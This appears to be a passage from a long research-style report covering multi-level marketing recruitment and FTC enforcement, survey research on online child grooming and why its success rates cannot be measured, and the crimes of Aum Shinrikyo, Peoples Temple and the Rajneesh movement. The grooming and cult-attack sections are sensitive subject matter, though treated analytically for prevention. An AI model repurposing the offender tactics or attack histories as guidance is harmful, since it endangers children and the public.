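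American law makes much the same distinction. The usual starting point is still the definition of a pyramid scheme in the FTC's 1975 ruling against Koscot Interplanetary, a cosmetics company. Participants pay for the right to sell a product and for the right to earn recruitment rewards that are unrelated to sales to the product's "ultimate users". Koscot had described a network of 400,000 "beauty advisors" who each earned over $8,000 a year in commission. Hudson and colleagues recount that an FTC judge calculated this would require $8.6 billion of retail sales, when all companies together sold only $5.1 billion of such products.

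The FTC (1979) found that Amway, which sells household goods and vitamins, had fixed prices and misrepresented earnings but was not a pyramid scheme. Amway did not pay people simply for recruiting, and it had rules against stockpiling. Distributors had to resell at least 70% of what they bought each month, show that they had sold to ten retail customers, and buy back unsold stock from recruits who left. However, sales to a distributor's own recruits counted towards the 70%.

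The Koscot definition doesn't settle whether Dana is an ultimate user of the vitamins she buys and takes herself. Her purchases are ordinary sales if she wanted the vitamins anyway, but closer to an entry fee if she bought them only to qualify for commission. Direct Selling News (2025), a trade publication, complains that the FTC's more recent guidance replaces the Koscot definition with a subjective one.

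In September 2026 the FTC and the state of Washington accused Amway and two affiliated training groups of deceiving recruits. They alleged that the groups told participants to buy a set amount every month, whether or not they could resell it, and to report sales that never happened. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway* (2026) reports the allegation that participants bought more than three-quarters of the products Amway sold in the United States in recent years. In 2019 a senior Amway executive wrote that selling to customers was "not rewarded, not taught by leaders and difficult".

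Amway and the two groups agreed to pay $225 million, the FTC's largest recovery from a multi-level marketing company. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amway agrees to $225 million settlement over sales and earnings claims*, Amway disputes the agencies' account, no court has ruled on the allegations, and a judge must approve the settlement. If the allegations are true, the resale rule that helped Amway in 1979 had stopped working. The proposed order again requires participants to resell 70% of their purchases, this time with receipts for customers and independent audits.

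### From a list of names to a monthly order

New participants in multi-level marketing commonly begin by listing everyone they know. Members of AARP's focus groups said that many companies advise recruits to approach friends and relatives first. In the survey that followed, friends had recruited 34% of participants and family members had recruited 12%.

Dana would be suspicious if a stranger told her she could replace her salary by selling vitamins. She believes the same claim from Claire because Claire has never lied to her. But Claire joined only last month and is repeating what her own recruiter said, so she could be honest and still be wrong about what sellers earn.

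Some recruiters also hide what they are inviting people to. The FTC alleged that Amway's training groups approached many people without mentioning Amway at first, and instead offered them an exclusive chance to learn from a person or couple who had made enough money to retire in their 20s or 30s.

Next, Dana makes a starter purchase. One former participant told the FTC that they spent $1,000 on an initial product pack and were then encouraged to buy more each month to keep their rank. If foot-in-the-door research applies here, the first purchase makes the next a little more likely. Unsold vitamins also give Dana a practical reason to keep trying. But about two-thirds of participants in the AARP survey had invested less than $1,000 in total, though many could not remember the amount.

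Claire and the people above her are now Dana's team. They hold meetings, celebrate promotions and tell stories about people who nearly gave up before they succeeded. This encouragement can also be expensive. Another former participant listed weekly meetings at $5 to $10, quarterly conferences at about $100 plus travel, and a subscription to the team's audio recordings.

When Dana earns nothing, her team tells her she hasn't worked hard enough. Hudson and colleagues reviewed income statements from 70 companies, and 64 of these attributed earnings to hard work, leadership or individual skill and effort. One promised that "the harder you work, the more money you will earn". Several mentioned market conditions, but none plainly warned that weak demand or too many sellers could limit earnings.

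DeLiema and colleagues provide a rough test of this explanation. Participants who worked longer hours tended to make larger profits, but those who lost money also tended to lose more the longer they worked, with a correlation of 0.27 in both cases. People who lost between $10,000 and $24,999 had worked about 21 hours a week, compared with 23 hours for people who made that much. Only a few people lost that much, so the comparison is shaky, but it suggests that effort increases the size of gains and losses more than the chance of success.

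Regulators have begun to treat recruiters' explanations for low earnings as possible deception. In 2026 the FTC settled with two senior recruiters for LifeWave, a health products company that paid no commission to 79% of its active participants in 2024. The order bars the recruiters from misrepresenting why participants do not earn much.

### Many start and few continue

The FTC staff knew of more than 600 multi-level marketing companies, but found income statements on the websites of only 79 in 2022. The 70 statements they reviewed came from a second search in February 2023. The companies that published them may not be typical, and only 11 of the statements clearly included all participants. One company published a table in which over 80% of participants were in the lowest rank, with an average income of $528 a year. In a block of text above the table, the company disclosed that it had left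 out the 52% of participants who earned no commission.

The staff could calculate the share of participants who were paid nothing by the company for 27 companies. It ranged from 3.6% to 90% and was above half at 17 of them. For 33 companies, the staff could estimate the share who received $1,000 or less in a year, which was more than half at 32 of them. Most of these figures ignore expenses, which makes participants look better off than they were. At least nine of the 33 companies also left out some or all of the profit from reselling products, which makes participants look worse off.

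AARP researchers screened 7,917 members of a nationally representative panel in 2017, then surveyed 601 people who had taken part in multi-level marketing and 415 who had not. When asked what they had made after expenses, 47% of those who had taken part said they had lost money, 27% said they had broken even and 25% said they had made a profit. More than half of those who made a profit made less than $5,000 in their whole time with the company. Many were recalling events from years earlier, so the amounts are rough.

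In the same survey, 43% of those who had never taken part said someone had asked them and they had declined. That is about 40% of all American adults, while 7.7% had joined, so about one in six of the people who had been asked eventually joined. The rate per invitation must be lower, because many people receive several. Of those who declined, 60% thought the business was a scam, so a friend's invitation was often not enough to overcome the industry's reputation. In Verasight's *Most Americans see multi-level marketing as misleading or a scam* (2025), 62% of Americans thought multi-level marketing was either a scam or misleading about what people could earn.

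Of those who joined, 44% worked at it for less than a year. A few of these had only just started, but 85% of everyone surveyed had given up multi-level marketing altogether.

Good figures for yearly turnover are scarce. One company in the FTC review claimed that its retention rate was more than triple an industry average of 15–20%. It gave no source for that average and had an interest in making its rivals look bad. If the average refers to a single year, at least 80% of distributors leave within a year, far more than in the AARP survey. Both figures could be roughly right, because someone who bought one starter kit and lost interest may not think of herself as a former distributor.

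A friend's recommendation gets many people to start, but it doesn't keep most of them going. The most common reasons people gave for leaving were feeling awkward about selling to friends and relatives (39%), earning less than they expected (36%) and disliking having to sell all the time (35%). Nobody controlled their housing or their other friendships, and they could leave by cancelling an order. Such control may be why people stay longer in religious groups, but another possible reason is that Ruth had no way to check her group's teaching comparable to the bank statement that shows Dana whether the promise was true.

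### Why the fourteenth level never fills

If everyone recruits five people, the first level below the founder has 5 people, the second has 25 and the fourteenth has 5¹⁴, or 6.1 billion. The fourteen levels together would contain 7.6 billion people, more than nine-tenths of the world's population, including children. If the scheme added one level a month, it would run out of people to recruit in just over a year.

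This proves that not everyone can recruit five people, but it doesn't explain why real schemes stop growing long before they run out of strangers to recruit. The industry's trade body, the Direct Selling Association, counted 14.6 million participants in the United States in 2022, or about one adult in 18. Yet a quarter of the former participants in the AARP survey said they had left partly because too many others were selling the same thing.

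The supply of friends runs out first. Dana lists 100 people, and one in 20 of those who hear about the vitamins for the first time will join. If nobody had approached them before, she would get five recruits. But she and Claire have many friends in common, and 60 of the 100 have already turned Claire down. Of the remaining 40, two join. If one of them quits before inviting anybody, Dana is left with one active recruit, and the team has stopped growing. Each recruit also makes selling harder, since a friend who joins no longer buys from Dana at full price and starts looking for customers among the same people.

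Dana might still have free evenings, but she has nobody left to call. She could make new friends to recruit, but each would take months, and the vitamins would have to be worth that effort. Companies can still last for decades by replacing the people who leave and expanding into new countries. They also recruit some of the same people repeatedly. Nearly half of the survey participants had joined more than one company, which suggests that lasting traits or interests make some people easier to recruit than others.

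Close communities may also pass on warnings. *Participation and Losses in Multi-Level Marketing* (2022) used records of 350,000 people from an FTC settlement with one large company. Refund cheques, a rough measure of losses, were larger in counties with more inequality and weaker community ties (less social capital). But county averages can't show whether the people who lost most had few friends themselves.

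### Discounts and side income

The industry replies that many participants are not trying to build a business. The Direct Selling Association described 7.9 million of the 14.6 million as "discount buyers" who had signed up to get products cheaply. If that is right, it makes little sense to count them as failed sellers.

The AARP survey does not support this as an explanation for most of the losses. Discounts were one reason for joining for 43% of participants, but the only reason for just 9%. Even if we assume that all of that 9% lost money and exclude them, about 42% of the remaining participants lost money and no more than 28% made a profit. People who only wanted discounts could often join as "preferred customers" instead, and the association counted a further 33.1 million people who had joined that way.

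In April 2026 the FTC filed a complaint that challenged Forever Living, which sells health products, for implying that participants without earnings had joined for the discount and chosen not to pursue the business. The FTC alleged that nearly 90% of participants had received no income from the company, and that the company had no basis for suggesting they weren't trying to earn any.

The claim that people join for a modest side income is more plausible, because most participants work part-time. In the AARP survey, 57% did not feel the company had misled them about their chances, and 25% said taking part had helped their relationships with friends and family, while 16% said it had harmed them. But even a modest income was unusual in the companies the FTC pursued. The median Amway bonus in 2023 was $139 before expenses, according to the complaint. After two years, more than 89% of Forever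 Living's new participants had not recovered their start-up cost of just over $300 from the company. Edgeworth Economics' *Examining the FTC’s Stance on Representations of Business Expenses* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official could not recall the agency ever challenging claims of "extra" or "supplemental" income before that case.

In January 2025, the FTC proposed a general rule against misleading earnings claims, which would let it seek refunds and civil penalties more easily. Gum (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the rule would burden legitimate businesses and that the FTC's analysis wrongly assumed the agency would stop bringing cases without it. The FTC has continued to bring cases, but a settlement comes after people have lost their money. In the AARP survey, 65% of participants said they would not join the same company again, knowing what they know now.

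## Online grooming of children and what is known of its success rates

Grooming means building trust with a child in order to abuse them sexually. A child can't consent to sexual activity with an adult, so when researchers write that a child "complied" with a request, they mean only that the offender got what he asked for. Online grooming is relevant to the dispute over low success rates because one adult can contact many children, and most of those who ignore him never appear in studies.

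### Stages that often overlap

O'Connell's *A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices* (2003) divides online grooming into five stages. The adult forms a friendship, deepens it into what feels to the child like a close relationship, judges the risk that somebody will find out, makes the relationship exclusive, and then introduces sex. Prevention workers still use this model. Stop It Now's *The different stages of sexual communication with children* offers a shorter version to adults worried about their own behaviour, so that they can see where a conversation is heading and avoid it.

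The *Guide to Online Grooming of Children* (2022) adapts a different model, by the psychologists Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic. The model begins earlier, when the offender selects a victim, and then covers isolation, trust and sexual content. It also covers the period after the abuse has begun, when the offender tries to stop the child from telling anyone and his hold over the child can look much like coercive control.

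Both models help people to recognise grooming. An adult wanting a child to keep a friendship secret is a warning sign, whatever else has happened. But a list of stages suggests an orderly progression that later research found offenders often don't follow.

*Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* analysed conversations between 38 men and real children. The men used tactics in no fixed order, mainly requests for sexual activity. The researchers also identified three groups of men with different patterns of tactics. A 2012 European project led by Stephen Webster also found differences among offenders. Some believed they were in a romance and spent a long time talking to the child, while others talked mostly about sex and took little interest in the child's life. For *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming* (2024), Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues interviewed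 14 men who had groomed children online and suggested that they had come to it through a search for social connection, addictive behaviour, or fantasy and role play.

Gradual relationship-building is therefore only one pattern, and these samples are too small to show how common it is. A child who has been warned only about adults who slowly befriend children may not realise that a sexual request from an adult in a first conversation is also abuse and worth reporting.

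### Contact, solicitation, compliance and meeting

Surveys of online abuse variously measure how many children talk to an adult stranger, receive a sexual request, do something sexual online, or meet the adult in person. Headlines often don't distinguish between these, although far more children experience the first two than the last.

Most of the figures come from young people recalling their childhood. *Experiences and Perceptions of Online Sexual Solicitation and Grooming of Minors* (Greene-Colozzi, 2020) surveyed 1,133 undergraduates at two American public institutions. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022) surveyed 2,639 people aged 18 to 28 from a nationally representative panel. *Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* (Jones, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,886 incidents in which somebody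 had used threats or strong pressure to try to get a person under 18 to send a sexual image.

Australia has two national surveys of online child sexual victimisation. *Prevalence and characteristics of online child sexual victimization* covers 3,500 people aged 16 to 24 surveyed in 2021. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, summarises it in *1 in 4 girls sexually propositioned online before adulthood*. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*.

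| What happened before age 18 | Starting group | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to an adult stranger online | All students surveyed | About 25% | Greene-Colozzi |
| An adult solicited them online | Australians aged 16–24 in 2021 | 17.7% | eSafety |
| An adult solicited them online | Australians aged 16–18 in 2026 | 11.3% | Cubitt and colleagues |
| An adult groomed them online | Americans aged 18–28 | 5.4% | Finkelhor and colleagues |
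| Sent a sexual image | Incidents of pressure or threats, from anyone | 55.6% | Jones and colleagues |
| Met the adult in person | Those who had an intimate online relationship with an adult stranger | 38% | Greene-Colozzi |

The last two rates are high because they exclude every child who ignored or blocked the adult before any pressure or intimacy developed.

In Greene-Colozzi's survey, 23% of the students recalled a long, intimate conversation with an adult stranger that followed a pattern of grooming. If the 38% refers to these students, about 100 of the 1,133 surveyed met the adult. Of those who met, 68% reported sexual intercourse, which would be about 6% of everyone surveyed. These numbers may be too high for young Americans in general, because the recruitment notice described the research as being about people who had used chatrooms. This could have attracted students with something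 to report, although 41% of the sample had not used chatrooms.

Finkelhor and colleagues found a far lower rate than Greene-Colozzi's 23%. Only 18.7% of the people in their grooming category, or about 1% of the whole sample, reported an adult they knew solely online. Much of the gap must come from definitions. Finkelhor and colleagues counted sexual requests and exchanges involving adults, and did not ask whether the adult had first built trust. Greene-Colozzi asked about intimate conversations, some of which apparently included no sexual request, since only 17% of the students said an adult stranger had solicited them online.

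The surveys also seem to differ on who the offenders are. In the Australian data from 2021, 86.7% of the adults who solicited children were strangers. In the American grooming category, 79.5% of victims reported an offender they knew offline, and 70.8% reported an adult aged 18 to 25. Both findings can be right, because strangers may send most of the requests while people the child knows account for most of the longer episodes. But the American method also raises the share of offenders known to the victim, because the grooming category left out solicitors whom the young person could not identify as adults. In about three-quarters of solicitation episodes, the young person knew little about the solicitor. Finkelhor, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2024) found that prevalence rates can vary greatly with how researchers classify such missing information.

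The fall from 17.7% to 11.3% in Australia is hard to interpret. Cubitt and colleagues say the two results align given the differences in sampling, but that is a generous reading, because 17.7% is well outside their margin of error (9.9% to 12.8%). The whole fall was among girls, from 26.3% to 14.6%, while the rate for boys hardly changed (7.6% and 7.8%). Girls may have become safer, but the difference could also lie in who answered, because the newer survey covered a narrower age range and used an online panel, where 1,894 of the 39,196 people invited ended up in the sample.

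Worldwide estimates vary just as much. Fry, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prevalence estimates and nature of online child sexual exploitation and abuse* that 12.5% of children were solicited online in the past year. Fry later led an analysis of 147 studies in 60 countries that put the figure at nearly 7% for the past year and about 27% over a whole childhood, according to DDI's *One in four children face online sexual exploitation and abuse*.

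Most child sexual abuse still begins in person. In *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity*, 6.0% of 1,511 cases reported to the judicial authorities began online. The victims in these online cases were mostly adolescent girls who saw the offender as a friend or boyfriend, and penetrative abuse was about twice as common as in the other cases. This does not show that online contact leads to worse abuse, because families may be less likely to report online contact that stopped at messages, in which case only the more serious cases would reach a court.

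### The attempts that nobody counts

Researchers have rough estimates of how many children did what an offender asked, but almost no data on how many children offenders approached, so they can't calculate a success rate per attempt.

Someone who deleted a stranger's message at 13 may not remember it at 23. Surveys also count the children approached rather than the approaches. In the 2026 Australian survey, the typical person solicited by an adult recalled three occasions, but the survey did not establish how each one ended. Jones and colleagues asked about the outcome of each incident, but only when the young person remembered threats or strong pressure. They also recruited through social media advertisements and sought out people with experience of sexual images. Their figure of 55.6% therefore can't be the rate at which children in general give in to such requests, let alone the rate at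 which adults' first messages lead to abuse.

Data on convicted offenders are no better for estimating success rates. Police usually find these offenders because a child or parent reported them or because they wrote to an undercover officer, so the data probably leave out offenders whom every child ignored and those whose victims never told anyone.

The chat logs that researchers study most come from undercover stings in which an adult decoy poses as the child. *Linguistic analysis of chat transcripts from child predator undercover sex stings* (2017) used 590 such transcripts. A decoy keeps talking to gather evidence, whereas a real child might have stopped replying after the first message. These transcripts can show what offenders write, but they contain no refusals by children, and the decoy's answers influence how far and how fast the conversation goes.

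Schulz, Bergen and colleagues surveyed 2,828 adult internet users for *Online Sexual Solicitation of Minors*, recruiting some of them through websites related to paedophilia, and 4.5% said they had solicited adolescents. In *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes*, a survey of 4,918 men in Australia, Britain and the United States, 6.0% reported some kind of online sexual offending against children. These are percentages of adults who admitted offending, regardless of how many children each one approached.

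Most online grooming does not appear in police records. British police recorded about 7,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year, according to The Independent. The United Kingdom has more than six million children aged 10 to 17, so if adults solicited only 1% of them in a year, there would be over 60,000 victims.

Better surveys would help, but few researchers have built the tools for them. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* reviewed 218 questionnaires and scales, of which 13 covered online grooming and only three of those had been validated. Platforms could in principle do more because they hold records of unanswered messages, but they would have to work out which of the millions of such messages came from adults with sexual intentions.

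### A low rate and many victims

An offender who rarely succeeds can still abuse several children if he contacts enough of them. If one child in 200 did what an offender asked, an offender who contacted 1,000 children would abuse five. Someone who looked only at the other 995 might conclude that children resist very well. The same arithmetic applied to Mormon missionaries going door to door, but they had to walk between houses, while an online offender can move from one child to the next much faster.

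How much an offender's limited time restricts the harm he can do depends on his approach. An adult who builds a relationship over weeks, as romance-baiting fraudsters do with their victims, can maintain only a limited number at once. An adult who makes a sexual request almost immediately spends little time on each child and no more on those who ignore him. His low success rate would then reflect screening for children who respond more than a shortage of time, and it would be weak evidence of how the same children would respond to someone they had come to trust.

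Jones and colleagues provide some evidence on trust. From their figures, young people sent an image in about 77% of incidents involving a dating partner, compared with about 52% of those involving a stranger or someone known only online. The rate was lowest for friends and acquaintances, at about 43%, so knowing someone offline did not by itself make a young person more likely to comply. A romantic tie may have made refusing feel harder. About half of all the incidents involved adults, so many of the dating partners were probably other teenagers.

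Incidents that lasted a month or longer were also more likely to end with an image, even after adjusting for the relationship and the number of requests. This seems to support the bottleneck argument, but the image could also have come first and made the incident longer, since somebody who has obtained one image may demand others.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI has changed any of this. In the 2026 Australian survey, 8.6% of the adolescents whom an adult had solicited said that AI was involved, which is about 1% of all the adolescents surveyed. The question covered everything from altered images and voices to chatbots, so the answers don't show that AI systems conducted the conversations. Many respondents also could not have known whether AI was involved.

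### Protective measures that researchers have tested

Children often tell nobody. In the study by Jones and colleagues, young people told someone before they turned 18 in only 28% of incidents, and they were less likely to do so if they had sent an image (24%) than if they had not (32%). Those who had sent one also reported more harm, including thoughts of hurting themselves. A campaign that only tells children never to send an image may make those who have already sent one feel that they are to blame. They need to hear that they can still get help.

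Finkelhor and colleagues recommend adding online safety to existing programmes on sex education, bullying and dating violence, which have a longer record of testing than separate internet safety lessons. In a pilot of *Safety.Net*, one of the newer programmes, children aged about 12 who took part did better than those who had no programme, and its developers thought it especially promising against grooming. But the pilot compared 120 participants with only 45 other children. In the comparison group, 44% were in the youngest school year, against 22% of the participants, so the two groups may have faced different risks from the start.

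The strongest test is a randomised trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese service where people chat through avatars and most users are teenagers. In *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) used records of who interacted with whom to identify accounts at high risk of breaking the rules against sexual grooming or of being targeted. Over four and a half months in 2022, the service sent a warning to about 12,800 of these accounts and none to a similar number. The service told recipients that their activity resembled that of people who had run into trouble before, and reminded them not to share contact details, arrange to meet or send pictures of themselves.

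Women and girls committed fewer violations and were targeted less, and the effect lasted 12 weeks. A child who sends a picture because an offender manipulated them counts as breaking the rules, so the fall in violations may partly reflect fewer victims complying. The trial took users' sex and age from their avatars, which usually but not always match the user, and counted only violations that moderators noticed. CyberAgent, which runs the service, took part in the research.

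The warning had only a limited effect on men, whom the system had rated as the higher risk. It seems to have made possible targets cautious more than it deterred possible offenders. In their interviews with 14 men, Wefers and colleagues looked for ways to deter offenders, but the men could only suggest what might have stopped them. Takano and colleagues cite a British campaign by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, that warned potential offenders about the law and the harm to children and directed them to a helpline. Calls to a helpline show that some people sought help, but not how many children it protected.

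## What devoted followers enabled Aum Shinrikyo, Peoples Temple and others to do

A high-demand group can recruit very few of the people it approaches and still gather thousands of followers, as Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, Peoples Temple in California and Guyana, the Rajneesh movement in Oregon and the Unification Church in Japan all did. These four show what such groups can do, but they are among the most notorious of the past half-century, and most groups of their size never attack anybody.

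### Aum Shinrikyo's recruits

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. The fullest account of what his followers did is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They interviewed several of Asahara's former lieutenants, some of them on death row.

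Aum Shinrikyo had 1,300 members in mid-1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership in 1995 at about 10,000, and CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* adds 30,000 in Russia. Far fewer were renunciates, who gave Aum everything they owned, broke with their families and lived in its communes. There were 3 renunciates at the end of 1986, 30 a year later, 117 at the end of 1988, 390 at the end of 1989 and more than 1,000 by 1995. Asahara had said he needed 30,000 to save the world from destruction.

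Aum attracted some very well-educated people. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and done research at Kobe Steel. Fumihiro Joyu had a master's degree in telecommunications and left Japan's space agency after a month to become a renunciate. Seiichi Endo was a graduate student working on viruses, Masami Tsuchiya was a chemist, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Kiyohide Hayakawa had planned golf courses and housing estates for a construction firm.

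These six men wanted enlightenment or supernatural powers, and all had found the group by the spring of 1989, before its weapons programmes began. Asahara had not sought them out to make weapons. Murai and Hayakawa came to Aum through its publications, and Joyu was a devoted reader of a magazine about the paranormal that had featured Asahara. Tsuchiya, however, went to his first session with a friend. The group's most useful recruits therefore fit Lewis's finding that friends are not always a movement's main point of contact.

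### From a hidden death to murder

In September 1988 an Aum member drowned during a training exercise. The group was about to apply for legal recognition as a religion, and Asahara told his senior followers that publicity would slow it down. When he asked what they thought, nobody disagreed, and they secretly burned the body.

A friend of the dead man had seen what happened. When the friend decided to leave the group a few months later, Asahara had five senior members kill him. In November 1989 six followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

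One of the first victim's killers testified that Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed that somebody else would speak up if they were doing something wrong. A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, but nobody in these groups was willing to dissent first.

Nakagawa had been a renunciate for only about two months when he took part in the Sakamoto murders. He became depressed afterwards, and Asahara had him confined for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that he came out calmer and trusting Asahara more. When they asked whether the later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

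According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out Aum's attacks. That is about one in 800 of its Japanese members. The rest supplied money and labour, and many who worked in the weapons facilities probably did not know what the facilities were for. The crimes also bound the inner circle together, because each member had committed serious crimes and could incriminate the others if he left.

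### An election and two attacks

Asahara first tried to gain power legally. In the parliamentary election of February 1990, Aum put up 25 candidates and spent about $7 million. Followers sang and danced in the streets in papier-mâché masks of Asahara's face. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district, or 0.4%, and no Aum candidate won. His vote total was less than half of Aum's membership, although many members lived outside the district.

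Aum also lost some of its most committed members through the campaign. Many renunciates had left the communes to canvass, and after seeing ordinary life again they returned to it. One of the men who had murdered the Sakamotos fled with $1.5 million, then bargained with Asahara over how much he could keep in return for his silence. These departures are some of the better evidence that isolation had been keeping people in the group, because it was Asahara who had sent the canvassers out, for his own reasons.

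Joyu recalled that Asahara had planned to treat defeat as a sign from God to proceed with destruction. Over the next five years Aum repeatedly tried to make biological weapons, and several times released what it had made in and around Tokyo. Researchers know of nobody who became ill from these releases. Aum also bought land in Australia to look for uranium, acquired a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and sent members to an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's ideas about causing earthquakes.

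Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 followers released it in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the group. Seven people died at the time and an eighth in 2008. On 20 March 1995 followers released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Danzig and colleagues give 13 deaths and about 6,000 people treated in hospital, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites an American government count of 12 deaths. A fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020.

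Aum hurried the subway attack because it expected a police raid. The raid came two days later, and within weeks the police had arrested Asahara and most of the inner circle. Japan hanged 13 of them, including Asahara, in 2018.

### Why obedience made the work worse

Obedience helped Aum start its weapons programmes. Asahara could order one, staff it and fund it without persuading anyone that it was a good idea. Nakagawa said the group had all the money it needed in the early 1990s. But Danzig and colleagues conclude that the same obedience, together with secrecy, badly damaged the work.

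To keep the programmes secret, Asahara gave the work to followers he already trusted. Aum could not advertise for missing skills as a company or government could, so it chose the nearest match among its believers. Endo, for example, had trained in virology but ran a programme based on bacteria. Secrecy also made it hard to find out why the programme kept failing. Endo blamed the equipment and others blamed what he had produced, but they could not ask an outsider who was right.

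Rank in Aum depended on spiritual attainment and loyalty. Endo owed his high position largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money, and that position protected his programme through repeated failures. Tsuchiya was a much more capable scientist but had almost no influence, because the leaders saw him as a quiet junior who supplied technical skills.

Asahara demanded results at short notice, and his subordinates treated even baffling orders as the will of God. In The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003), the journalist Shoko Egawa describes him as acting on impulse. As a result, his followers committed rash and obvious crimes. One of them dropped an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home, and Egawa thinks this may have delayed the investigation, because people could not believe that the group would be so careless.

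Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, also attributes the 1992 revival of the biological programme to Asahara's whims. When it failed again, Asahara decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time, rather than concluding that his people lacked the necessary skills.

Much of this account comes from men with reasons to shift the blame. A prisoner who says he only followed orders makes himself look less guilty. Danzig and colleagues considered this problem and found the prisoners credible, partly because their trials were long over and they often admitted their own responsibility. Endo, the head of the biological programme, refused to talk to the researchers, so the criticism of him comes from his former colleagues. This problem is harder to deal with, although nobody disputes that his programme failed.

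It is also unclear how much better a more open group would have done, because some of the work was difficult enough that it might have defeated a well-run organisation too. Followers who treat every setback as a test of faith are slow to learn from it, but they are also less likely to give up. Danzig and colleagues do not find Aum's failures reassuring, because the group kept returning to its projects after each one and eventually killed people.

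### Peoples Temple in San Francisco and Guyana

Jim Jones moved Peoples Temple from Indiana to rural northern California in 1965 and opened branches in San Francisco and Los Angeles in the early 1970s. The Temple probably had between 3,000 and 5,000 members, though Jones claimed as many as 20,000. Many members were black and had joined for its commitment to racial equality, and many were elderly. The Temple ran care homes, a free clinic and a drug programme, so its members included nurses, teachers, social workers and builders.

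Politicians valued Peoples Temple because Jones could send hundreds of people to a rally, picket line or doorstep campaign at a few hours' notice. In 1975 Temple members canvassed for George Moscone, a Democrat who won a run-off for mayor of San Francisco by fewer than 5,000 votes. Moscone appointed Jones to the city's Housing Authority in 1976, and Jones became its chairman in early 1977. The Temple also filled seats at a campaign event for Rosalynn Carter, whose husband was running for president, and Jones later exchanged letters with her.

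These favours led to the story that Jones had won the election for Moscone. Former members later said that buses had brought followers from outside the city to vote illegally. The district attorney had put Timothy Stoen, the Temple's own lawyer, in charge of investigating voter fraud in that election, and nobody has established how many such votes there were. The Temple's members included children and people living in Los Angeles, so their own votes, legal or not, could hardly have made up the whole margin. Their canvassing may have swayed other voters, but unions and neighbourhood groups canvassed too.

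Jones's seat on the Housing Authority gave him respectability and some influence over public housing, but he soon lost both. In the summer of 1977, former members told the magazine *New West* about beatings and financial abuse. Jones left for Guyana before the article appeared and resigned his seat from there.

A small Peoples Temple crew began clearing land in the Guyanese jungle in 1974. By late 1978 about 1,000 people lived at the settlement, Jonestown. They had built houses, a school and a clinic, and the older residents handed over their pension cheques. People there often ate little but rice, but after the deaths a court-appointed receiver traced more than $10 million belonging to the Temple, much of it in foreign banks.

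On 18 November 1978, Temple gunmen killed Congressman Leo Ryan, who had come to investigate Jonestown, and four other people at a nearby airstrip. A few hours later, 909 people, including Jones, died at Jonestown, and a Temple official killed her three children and herself in Guyana's capital, bringing the total deaths to 918.

Nearly 300 of the people who died at Jonestown were under 17 and another 200 were over 65, according to figures that Barker cites, though the deaths are often called a mass suicide. Adults gave the poison to the babies first. Jones had rehearsed the ritual several times, so some people may not have known at first that this time was real. Armed guards stood around the pavilion where they gathered. Only two of the dead at Jonestown had gunshot wounds, Jones and a nurse who was close to him, although Barker wrote in 1986 that several people were shot as they tried to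 escape into the jungle.

A tape recorder was running during the final meeting. One woman, Christine Miller, argued that the children deserved to live and asked whether it was too late to move to the Soviet Union, which Jones had been discussing for months. Jones replied calmly at first, and it was mainly other members who shouted her down.

### The Rajneesh movement and a county election

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, later known as Osho, bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in Wasco County, Oregon. Within three years they had built a town with an airstrip, a reservoir and a shopping centre. Several thousand people lived there at its height. Many of the followers were university graduates, including architects, engineers and lawyers.

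Rajneesh's followers took over the nearest village, Antelope, without breaking any law. It had about 40 residents, so a few dozen newcomers were enough to win its council elections in 1982. The county was much harder to win because it had about 20,000 people. Its government could block the movement's building plans, and two of its three commissioners faced election in November 1984.

To change the election result, the guru's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and her associates brought in several thousand homeless people from American cities and tried to register them as voters. They also planned to keep other voters at home by making them ill. In September and October 1984 they contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town, with salmonella. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

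Both plans failed. State officials required new voters to appear at hearings and show that they intended to live in the county, and the movement gave up the contest. The poisoning seems to have been a trial for a larger attack at the time of the election, but the larger attack never took place.

Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The conspiracy involved about a dozen people, roughly as many as carried out Aum's attacks, and stayed secret for almost a year. A split among the leaders exposed it. Sheela fled to Europe in September 1985, and Rajneesh publicly accused her of the poisoning and other crimes. She pleaded guilty and served a little over two years in prison. Rajneesh pleaded guilty to immigration offences and left the country, and the town's residents moved away.

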